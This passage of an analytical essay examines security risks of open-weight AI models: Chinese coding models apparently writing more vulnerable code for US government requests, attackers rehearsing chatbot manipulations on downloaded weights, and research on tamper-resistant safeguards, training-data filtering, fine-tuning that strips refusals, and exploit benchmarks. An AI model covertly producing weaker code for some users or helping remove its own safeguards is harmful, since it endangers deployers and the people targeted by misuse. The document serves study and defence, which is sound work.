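Tests of the Chinese models themselves have found troubling behaviour but no proof that anybody intended it. In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen compared four Chinese coding models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the request said it was for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude's score fell by 18%. Booz Allen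 wants the government to ban such models and sells the kind of testing it recommends, yet it accepts that it has no proof of intent and saw no model insert a backdoor. A deployer should avoid a model that writes worse code for it, whatever the cause. But the cause affects the remedy, because a developer would fix an accidental flaw in the next release but would hide a deliberate one better.

The remaining fear is that Beijing could order a developer to plant a backdoor. The chairs write that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing, which would give the government the means to do so. That does not show that Beijing has given such an order, and outsiders cannot read the report's classified annex. The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, but this does not change how the weights behave.

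Dependence on a supplier is a separate problem that would exist even if every Chinese model were sound. The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs also note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

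The comparison with Huawei exaggerates how much American companies depend on Chinese developers and understates how hard it is to tell where a Chinese model is in use. DoorDash's answer suggests that most uses of a model are far easier to replace than a radio mast. A Chinese developer also cannot switch off a copy that an American company has already downloaded. Weights cannot be recalled, which makes misusers hard to stop but also protects the deployer from its own supplier. The company depends on China only for newer versions. But a model is harder to find than a radio mast. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The public learned what was inside Composer 2 only because an independent developer worked it out. Before then, a Cursor customer who saw a warning about Moonshot's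 model would have had no reason to think it applied to them.

The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would alert the 200 uninformed deployers in the bank example. They also propose keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. This would protect those systems from a Chinese developer's backdoor, but not from poisoned data in an American model or from an altered copy of one. The list would help only customers who act on it. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security problems to save money up front.

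### Outsiders who attack a deployed chatbot

The software argument also holds when the weights are sound and the attacker is a stranger. Suppose the bank runs an open-weight model as a customer service chatbot, and someone wants to trick it into revealing another customer's details. The attacker can download the same model and practise on their own copy.

The bank loses its early warning when the attacker has a copy of the weights. If one hostile message in 1,000 works, an attacker without the weights has to send the live chatbot about 1,000 messages on average, and a bank that watches its logs may notice long before the attack succeeds. An attacker with a copy can test messages on it in private until one works, then send only that one to the bank's chatbot.

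The bank can try attacks on the same copy before any customer uses it. If it makes 5,000 attempts, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one will succeed. It then has to fix that weakness and keep searching, because the attacker may find a different one.

Anderson's theorem fits this case fairly well, because both sides search the same model for flaws and the defender wants to fix them. The bank also has an advantage that the theorem leaves out. The attacker can download the model, but not the bank's instructions, fine-tuning or filters, so a message that works on the downloaded copy may fail on the bank's chatbot. Anderson expected a software company's similar advantage to shrink, but the bank's may last longer, because outsiders can test these additions only by sending messages to the live chatbot, where the bank can see them.

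Safeguards that are useless against a misusing holder work when the holder is the victim. The bank keeps its outside filter on, and a stranger sending messages cannot remove it. The bank can also limit the chatbot to the logged-in customer's account, so that even a successful trick reveals no other customer's data. These protections last only while the bank controls its server. The attackers in Markovic's report took control of servers from the owners of exposed models. The bank also has to test the version it runs, since its own fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals.

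## Whether a safeguard can survive a hostile holder

A misuser who runs a copy of the bank's model can leave out the filter that blocks outsiders, so only the safeguards in the weights might still hinder misuse. Whether the developer still counts as a defender after release depends on how long those safeguards last. A safeguard that survived tampering would keep protecting targets from every copy, including copies the developer can no longer reach. If misusers can easily remove any safeguard, the targets have to defend themselves.

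The competing answers differ on whether a safeguard can survive a hostile holder, and this is the first of their differences that researchers can measure. Researchers attack their own models and record how much fine-tuning it takes to restore what a safeguard was meant to block.

### One move for the developer

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes protecting a large language model (LLM) as a game between two players. The "defender" is the developer, who builds a safeguard into the weights before release. The adversary then moves with full access to those weights, and the developer cannot respond. The developer does well if the model is useful when released and still safe after the adversary's move. Without the usefulness condition, the developer could simply overwrite the weights with noise, and nobody could misuse the result.

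The adversary can do only a limited amount of fine-tuning, such as 500 steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the adversary will not use a significant fraction of the computing power that went into training the model, since anyone with that much could train their own model without safeguards. This also limits tamper resistance, because a safeguard can't force a misuser to use more resources than the easiest other way of getting the same ability would take.

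Targets and deployers are not players in this game, though targets benefit if the developer wins. The developer also has its own reason to try. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that the law obliges developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, so a developer may be liable for what criminals do with its model if they can easily customise it.

### Training a model to resist alteration

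One approach is to rehearse the attack before release. Tamirisa and colleagues call their version TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It has five steps:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to be hard to remove.
2. The developer plays the misuser, fine-tuning the model for 64 steps on the material it is supposed to know nothing about.
3. The developer measures how much the attacked version has learned, and adjusts the original weights slightly so that the same attack would achieve less.
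4. The same adjustment also keeps the original model good at everything else.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 with varied attacks, 750 times in the main experiments.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here, attack(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack. L₁ is low when the attacked model still lacks the targeted knowledge, and E averages L₁ over the attacks. L₂ is low when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two aims.

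The choice of L₁ strongly affected how long the attacker was held back. Training the attacked model to stay undecided between possible answers eventually held the attacker back through all 64 steps of the attacker's training. The more obvious choice, making that training go as badly as possible, spoiled only the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that don't contain any. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other subjects, most 500 steps long. The last column gives scores on a broad test of other knowledge.

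| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best rival method after attack | Other knowledge, original and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The rival methods appeared effective until they were attacked, then lost most of their effect. Under attack, a model protected with TAR still scored close to random guessing on average. But its accuracy on other knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which affects honest deployers as well as misusers.

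TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks on a model with ordinary refusal training, harmful requests succeeded 72.5% of the time on average. With TAR the figure was 63.9%, a reduction too small to hinder a misuser much.

Even the stronger results did not hold up well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found TAR weaker against some kinds of attack that its training had not included, and expected targeted patches to fix this. But the misuser can study the finished model and choose an attack that the developer didn't patch.

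### Leaving the material out of the training data

A common explanation for these failures is that safety training only suppresses abilities the model still has, and fine-tuning removes the suppression. The other approach is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning has no suppressed ability to restore.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed in what the filter had removed.

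The filter first searched every document for terms typical of the unwanted biology and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. In the two-stage version, a small AI model read the rest and decided which to remove. The stricter version skipped this reading and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the main training data. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. The reading stage used less than 1% of the computing power that training used, so the extra computing is not a serious obstacle for a developer that is training a new model anyway.

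Models can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. Choosing the longest answer every time scored 46% on the original biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. Unlike TAR, filtering did not lower the models' scores on other subjects.

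The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas earlier methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One method in the comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid that safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models. This would let a deployer adapt a filtered model to its own business without accidentally bringing the dangerous knowledge back.

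The attack's 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two chips and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the bottleneck would be good data. Their biology documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting data could stop an amateur working alone, but not one who downloads a copy of the model that a richer group has already altered.

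Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards in the study resisted an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could find the same information without the model, so the model may add little in such cases.

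Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering would do more to hinder a misuser who needs knowledge to build a weapon than one who only needs a model willing to write abusive messages.

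### The dispute over the filtering result

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the interpretation of this experiment in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the filtered model's resistance is an artefact of its parameterisation, meaning the particular set of numbers that happens to represent it.

Many different sets of weights can give a model the same answers to every question, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. These versions can still learn at different speeds, because fine-tuning adjusts the individual weights and not the overall result. Rosati and colleagues took the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released and rewrote their weights without changing their answers, which took little compute and no extra data or training. They then fine-tuned each version three times, for 293 steps each time,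 and averaged the results.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Typical number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, weights rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, weights rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

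With its original weights, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. After the rewriting, it learned the training questions just as well. In the last row of the table, the rewritten unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the material that the filter removes, so a slow recovery doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

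Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for the parameterisation. Their results on held-out questions, which the model did not see during fine-tuning, support this less strongly. The filtered model started 14.7 points behind the unfiltered one on these questions, and rewriting recovered only 8.7 of those points. The remaining six-point gap could be chance, since results varied by several points from run to run. But held-out questions better reflect misuse, because a misuser wants the model to answer questions that the fine-tuning data did not answer.

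Their test was also much shorter, at 293 steps instead of about 10,000. It shows that a misuser can erase most of the early difference between the models with little training. It does not show how the two would compare after a long attack, or whether the rewritten model could master a subject it had never been trained on.

In a more general theoretical argument, Rosati and colleagues show that even proving a model contained no information about a dangerous task would not guarantee that relearning the task would be slow. For example, a tiny model might have one adjustable number, a, and answer aX when given an input X of either +1 or −1. The right answer is always X. If the developer publishes the model with a = 0, it answers 0 every time and reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and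 the model is then always right.

A version of the same model with two numbers, a and b, answers abX. If a = 0 and b = 1, it again answers 0 every time, and again learns the task in one step. If both numbers are 0, the answers are the same, but ordinary training never moves either number, because changing one while the other is 0 has no effect on the answer. Nobody could tell these two versions apart by questioning them before release, even though only the second resists ordinary training.

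The tiny model recovers quickly because its input already contains everything the task requires. A real model may be similar. Even if its developer removes every document about dangerous pathogens, the model is still trained on a great deal of ordinary biology, which could make the missing material easier to learn.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues never offered a guarantee, and warned that stronger attacks than theirs would probably recover more. Rosati and colleagues write that filtering may still be useful, and that their result limits only what it can certify. But 10,000 steps is not a sound estimate of the effort a misuser would need, because it describes one kind of attack on one version of the weights, and the misuser can change both.

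### What the official assessments conclude

International reviews of this research have been pessimistic. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have reversed "unlearning", a method meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. The 2026 edition concludes that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, estimates that current methods withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

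These figures are compatible because the number of examples measures how much material a misuser has to collect, while the number of steps measures how much computing they have to pay for. With 16 examples in each batch, as in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, one pass through 100 examples takes about six steps, and 300 steps would show the model each example 48 times. Both numbers are small for anyone who can fine-tune a model.

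Bengio and colleagues, writing almost a year before Rosati and colleagues published their challenge, were more hopeful about filtering. They thought it could prevent misuse more robustly, but they still described the methods for protecting open-weight models as "immature". They also pointed out that developers can hardly be sure of finding every harmful document in a very large dataset.

They also cite misuse outside the laboratory, where modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In that field at least, safeguards have not stopped misusers from altering the models.

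### Moonshot's filtered release

The filtering experiment used small models that could not compete with commercial ones. In October 2026 Moonshot reported the results of removing dangerous material from the training data of a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights.

According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, the company made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3, an earlier model with 2.8 trillion weights, much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training. The company traced the improvement to security material in a late stage of general training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both for the public release and kept the general programming tasks.

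Moonshot then measured the difference on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to produce an attack that runs code of its choice, with the software's usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

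| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that K3 fails, from 9.5% to 19%. But the later training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score, and the removal prevented only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The rest of the improvement must have come from general programming practice or from security material that Moonshot missed. Hacking ability seems to come from ordinary programming skill far more than knowledge of pathogens comes from ordinary biology, so filtering is a poor way to remove it. A developer that wanted to remove the ability completely might have to give up much of what customers want from a coding model.

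Moonshot's comparison does not test tamper resistance, because it compares two versions the company trained itself, and nobody had tried to put the missing material back into either. It is also not a fair test of O'Brien and colleagues' method, because they filtered the data from the beginning, whereas Moonshot started with a finished model and whatever K3 had already learned about security.

Tamper resistance matters little against a hostile holder of K3.1 Pro, because the model already solves 81% of the tasks as downloaded. If fine-tuning restored everything Moonshot left out, the score would be about 90%, so even a perfectly tamper-resistant safeguard would prevent a gain of only 9.5 points. The misuser could get half of those points by downloading DeepSeek's model instead.

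Moonshot's stated aim, reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own account, the model is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That limits how much the release adds to what attackers could already do, but Moonshot did not promise that the model would be safe in hostile hands.

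The company also argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, especially older systems that receive little attention. Those organisations lose the same 9.5 points as the misuser. They can fine-tune away refusals that get in their way, but they can't easily restore knowledge that the model never had. The better a safeguard resists tampering, the more it restricts defenders who downloaded the weights for full control. Providers of hosted models can avoid this conflict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter its model and connect it to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only.

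### The result that would settle the point

The developer would remain an effective defender after release if removing a safeguard took nearly as many resources as training the capability from scratch. The weights would then give a misuser no real shortcut to that capability, and a safeguard built once would protect targets from every copy, however old and wherever it was running.

The experiments so far have put back far less text than filtering removed. The strict filter in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues removed about 47 billion tokens, if the removed documents were of average length. Their attack put back 305 million, less than 1% of that amount. Much of the removed text was probably harmless, so a misuser might need far less than 47 billion tokens to overcome the model's resistance, but nobody has shown how many between those two figures would be enough.

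A convincing test would have to let attackers study the finished safeguard before choosing their method, which could include rewriting the weights, collecting new data or supplying documents while the model runs. The researchers would count the data, expert labour and computing the attack took. They would compare that total with what a misuser would need for the easiest alternative, which may be to teach the same skill to a different open-weight model that has no safeguard. They would also have to check that the protected model was still worth using, since TAR's resistance came with a large loss of ordinary knowledge.

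The challenge from Rosati and colleagues shows that no finite set of attacks can prove that a better one does not exist. But security engineers rely on many systems that nobody has proved secure, because skilled people have tried hard to break them and failed. If several independent teams spent close to the price of the capability trying to recover it from a model and failed, the developer would have a good claim to be defending targets from the holder, at least for that capability. If they recovered it for a thousandth of that price, the safeguard would have delayed the holder only briefly.

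## Whether public weights help attackers or targets more

If safeguards in the weights only delay misusers, a developer deciding whether to publish the weights has to estimate how much misusers and their targets would each gain from the model. Publishing a model that can break into web servers adds little danger if every criminal can already get one just as good.

### Harm compared with what

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. Many release decisions rely on it, but Zhang warns that the results can mislead, because comparisons need a shared baseline that is often hard to establish. For one attacker and one kind of harm, it is a subtraction:

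marginal risk = expected harm with the new model − expected harm with the best alternative

Suppose a new open-weight model lets its user break into 10 of every 100 systems. An amateur who could break into one with only a search engine gains nine more. If the amateur could already download a model that gets into eight, the gain is two. A professional team that gets into 12 by its own methods may gain nothing. Because the gain depends on the attacker and the alternative, nobody can check a developer's claim of "low marginal risk" unless the developer specifies both.

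The benefit of public weights to targets is likewise the harm they could prevent with the weights minus the harm they could prevent with the best alternative, perhaps a hosted model. Developers' tests before release have mostly measured only how much attackers gain.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers altered the model as a well-funded misuser might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has technical skill, can collect harmful training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. The alternatives they consider to gpt-oss-120b are three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own hosted model o3.

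The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it in biology, giving it a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 competition exercises. They did not publish the altered weights.

| Domain | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Generally the best, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 on outside tests | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others, about equal on outside tests | Better at long written answers, worse at correcting laboratory procedures |
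| Hacking | Not compared | Equal or worse | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and web pages rarely contained anything useful. No model, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an attacker on a live system would risk being noticed.

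OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level in either domain. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase what people could do with open models in biology, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

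OpenAI was judging its own product. Its researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined misuser might get more from the model than they did. Misusers can also apply better methods to their copies later, which no test before release can cover.

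The method is still useful, but the results are out of date. Every model that Wallace and colleagues evaluated in 2025 was well below the High level in hacking, and open-weight models have since become much better at it. Wallace and colleagues also advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because small increases in risk can accumulate.

### The gap between open and hosted models

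In May 2026 hosted models were far better than models with public weights at turning software flaws into attacks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the set of 898 tasks that OpenAI's agents were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face. Each task uses a real flaw: 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to build an attack that runs code it should not be able to run.

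For the main comparison, the researchers switched off the software's standard defences and used approved accounts without the providers' filters. They then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Access | Tasks solved | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted | 15 | 0 |
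| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved about 39 times as many tasks as GLM-5.1. Refusals explain little of the difference, because GLM-5.1 declined 23 tasks, and solving all of them would have raised its total to only 27.

But GPT-5.5's 120 successes came with OpenAI's usual filters off, and an ordinary criminal could not turn them off. When the researchers turned the filters back on and prompted the model normally, the filters blocked every attempt. A criminal without an approved account would therefore have done better with GLM-5.1, which succeeded four times, though one with a stolen approved account would have had little use for it. The researchers did not try to trick the filters, so a skilled attacker without an approved account might have had some success with GPT-5.5.

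In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like hosted models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the hosted Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

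Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, gives a similar figure for October, with GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, six to seven months behind the leading hosted models. In May, Epoch had found that open models were four months behind on average in general abilities. That gap was 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

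A gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability when progress comes in jumps. Anthropic's best result on ExploitGym's tasks rose from 15 to 157 between the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. An open model a few months behind could have scored nearly as well as the leaders before that jump and only about a tenth as well after it.

GLM-5.3 then made up much of the difference. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners therefore had Mythos Preview for about five months before anyone could download a model of similar ability.

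*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They conclude that the release made malicious people significantly more capable, though they accept that it also helps defenders. Anthropic sells competing hosted models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

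Attackers also care about price. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times DeepSeek's 28 cents. Someone who plans thousands of attempts may choose a cheaper model even if it is less capable.

### What attackers have done so far

The best account of real attacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations deal with intrusions. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use agent programs written for testing an organisation's own defences. They run these on "cheap, capable open models" or on hosted models, using illegally resold access. The most prominent program,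 Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission.

According to the NCSC, the attacks changed in speed, cost and persistence, but they exploited no new kind of weakness, and the tools gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's view that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

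The models may still have done harm. Suppose each attempt at an attack costs a criminal $500 in time and one attempt in 100 works, so each success costs $50,000. Only fairly rich targets are worth attacking at that cost. If a model cuts the cost of an attempt to $5, each success costs $500, and small charities and village schools become worth attacking too. Good practice would protect them, but small organisations are often the worst at it.

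The NCSC's account does not separate open models from resold access, so we cannot use it to estimate how many attacks would have happened without public weights. Without open models, some criminals would buy resold access to hosted ones. But providers can shut down the accounts behind that trade, while nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. Cheap resale therefore lowers the marginal risk of publishing weights only while the trade lasts.

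The rise began shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but that timing proves little either, because the attack programs were spreading at the same time. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker ran, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

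Three weeks before reporting the rise, the NCSC had warned that suppliers were finding far more flaws. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation.

Attackers often have easier ways in than exploiting a flaw, such as using a stolen password. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with stolen or misused credentials and 16% with phishing. The ability ExploitGym measures matters mainly for the first 20%, though that share could grow as exploits become cheaper.

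### Finding flaws and fixing them

A company with the weights can search its own code as thoroughly as an attacker can, but this protects it only if someone repairs what the search finds. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI is moving the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them. A model can generate suspicions cheaply. Somebody then has to check which are real, prepare a fix for each real flaw, and review and ship the fix. They express the cost of each accepted fix as

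(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c · π_s)

where C_G is the cost of generating reports, C_V of checking them, C_R of preparing fixes and C_T of reviewing and shipping them. N_c is the number of reports, and π_s is the share that describe genuine flaws.

They don't specify most of these values, so the following figures are invented. A model produces 1,000 reports for $10,000, and 200 of them are genuine. Checking each report takes an hour, preparing a fix takes five hours, and shipping it takes another five. Labour costs $100 an hour.

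| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 1,000 reports | 0 | $10,000 |
| Checking 1,000 reports | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Preparing 200 fixes | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Reviewing and shipping 200 fixes | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | $310,000 |

Each fix costs $1,550, and would still cost $1,500 if the model were free to run. If the model produced ten times as many reports of the same quality, the company would need 30,000 hours of labour. An attacker needs far less labour. If a quarter of the genuine flaws are exploitable, the attacker has to check about 20 reports on average to find an exploitable flaw, then build the attack.

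The attacker's advantage shrinks if models also do the checking and write the fixes, and Pesoli and colleagues expect them to help with both. Their main example is Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which connected Mythos Preview to its existing systems for testing and tracking bugs. Mythos found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

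Mozilla has a paid security team and a mature release process, both of which a volunteer maintaining a small library lacks. It also got these results from a hosted model available only to selected partners. The results are good evidence that capable models help well-staffed defenders, but they do not show that defenders need public weights. Pesoli and colleagues think defenders do need them, because relying on a few providers puts defenders' costs and access at risk.

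Even Mozilla's fixes could help attackers, because its programmers publish repairs to Firefox's code some time before users receive the update. An attacker can work backwards from a repair to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to do this. With only the information that was public when each version came out, the model built attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user simply opened a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

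The Epoch AI researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment. They spent a similar sum on Chrome without breaking in. Their attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. They reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it, so the model that built the attacks also helped improve the browser.

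Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, a hosted model, built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. With GLM-5.3, anyone can now do this without a provider's permission.

Mozilla and Google now update their browsers weekly, but a week may still be too long. If fixes appear evenly through the week and go out with the next update, an attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit has, on average, about three days to use it. One who needs 48 hours has a little under two days. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. That would give up some of the openness that Raymond praised, because outsiders could not examine a fix until users had it.

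Most targets are much slower than Mozilla. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, because a defence that a large supplier builds with open models can protect many customers at once, but each hospital still has to install it.

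Zhang cites a 2025 survey by Potter and colleagues as early evidence of a growing consensus among experts that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The experts answered before Mythos Preview or GLM-5.3 existed, and they gave forecasts rather than counts of attacks. Their view does fit the time repairs take, though, since attackers can use a new model at once while targets have to work through a backlog of repairs.

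### Harms that a target cannot repair

The case for public weights is strongest in software, because the attacker and the target can use the same ability on the same code. Targets of other harms may have much less use for the model.

| Harm | What a target could do with the weights | What else can protect the target |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Search its own code, investigate an intrusion | Prompt updates, strict limits on access |
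| Scams and fake news | Filter messages, train a detector | Payment checks, wary readers |
| Sexual deepfakes | Very little | Removal by websites, police action |
| Engineered pathogens | Very little | Screening of DNA orders, vaccines, public health measures |

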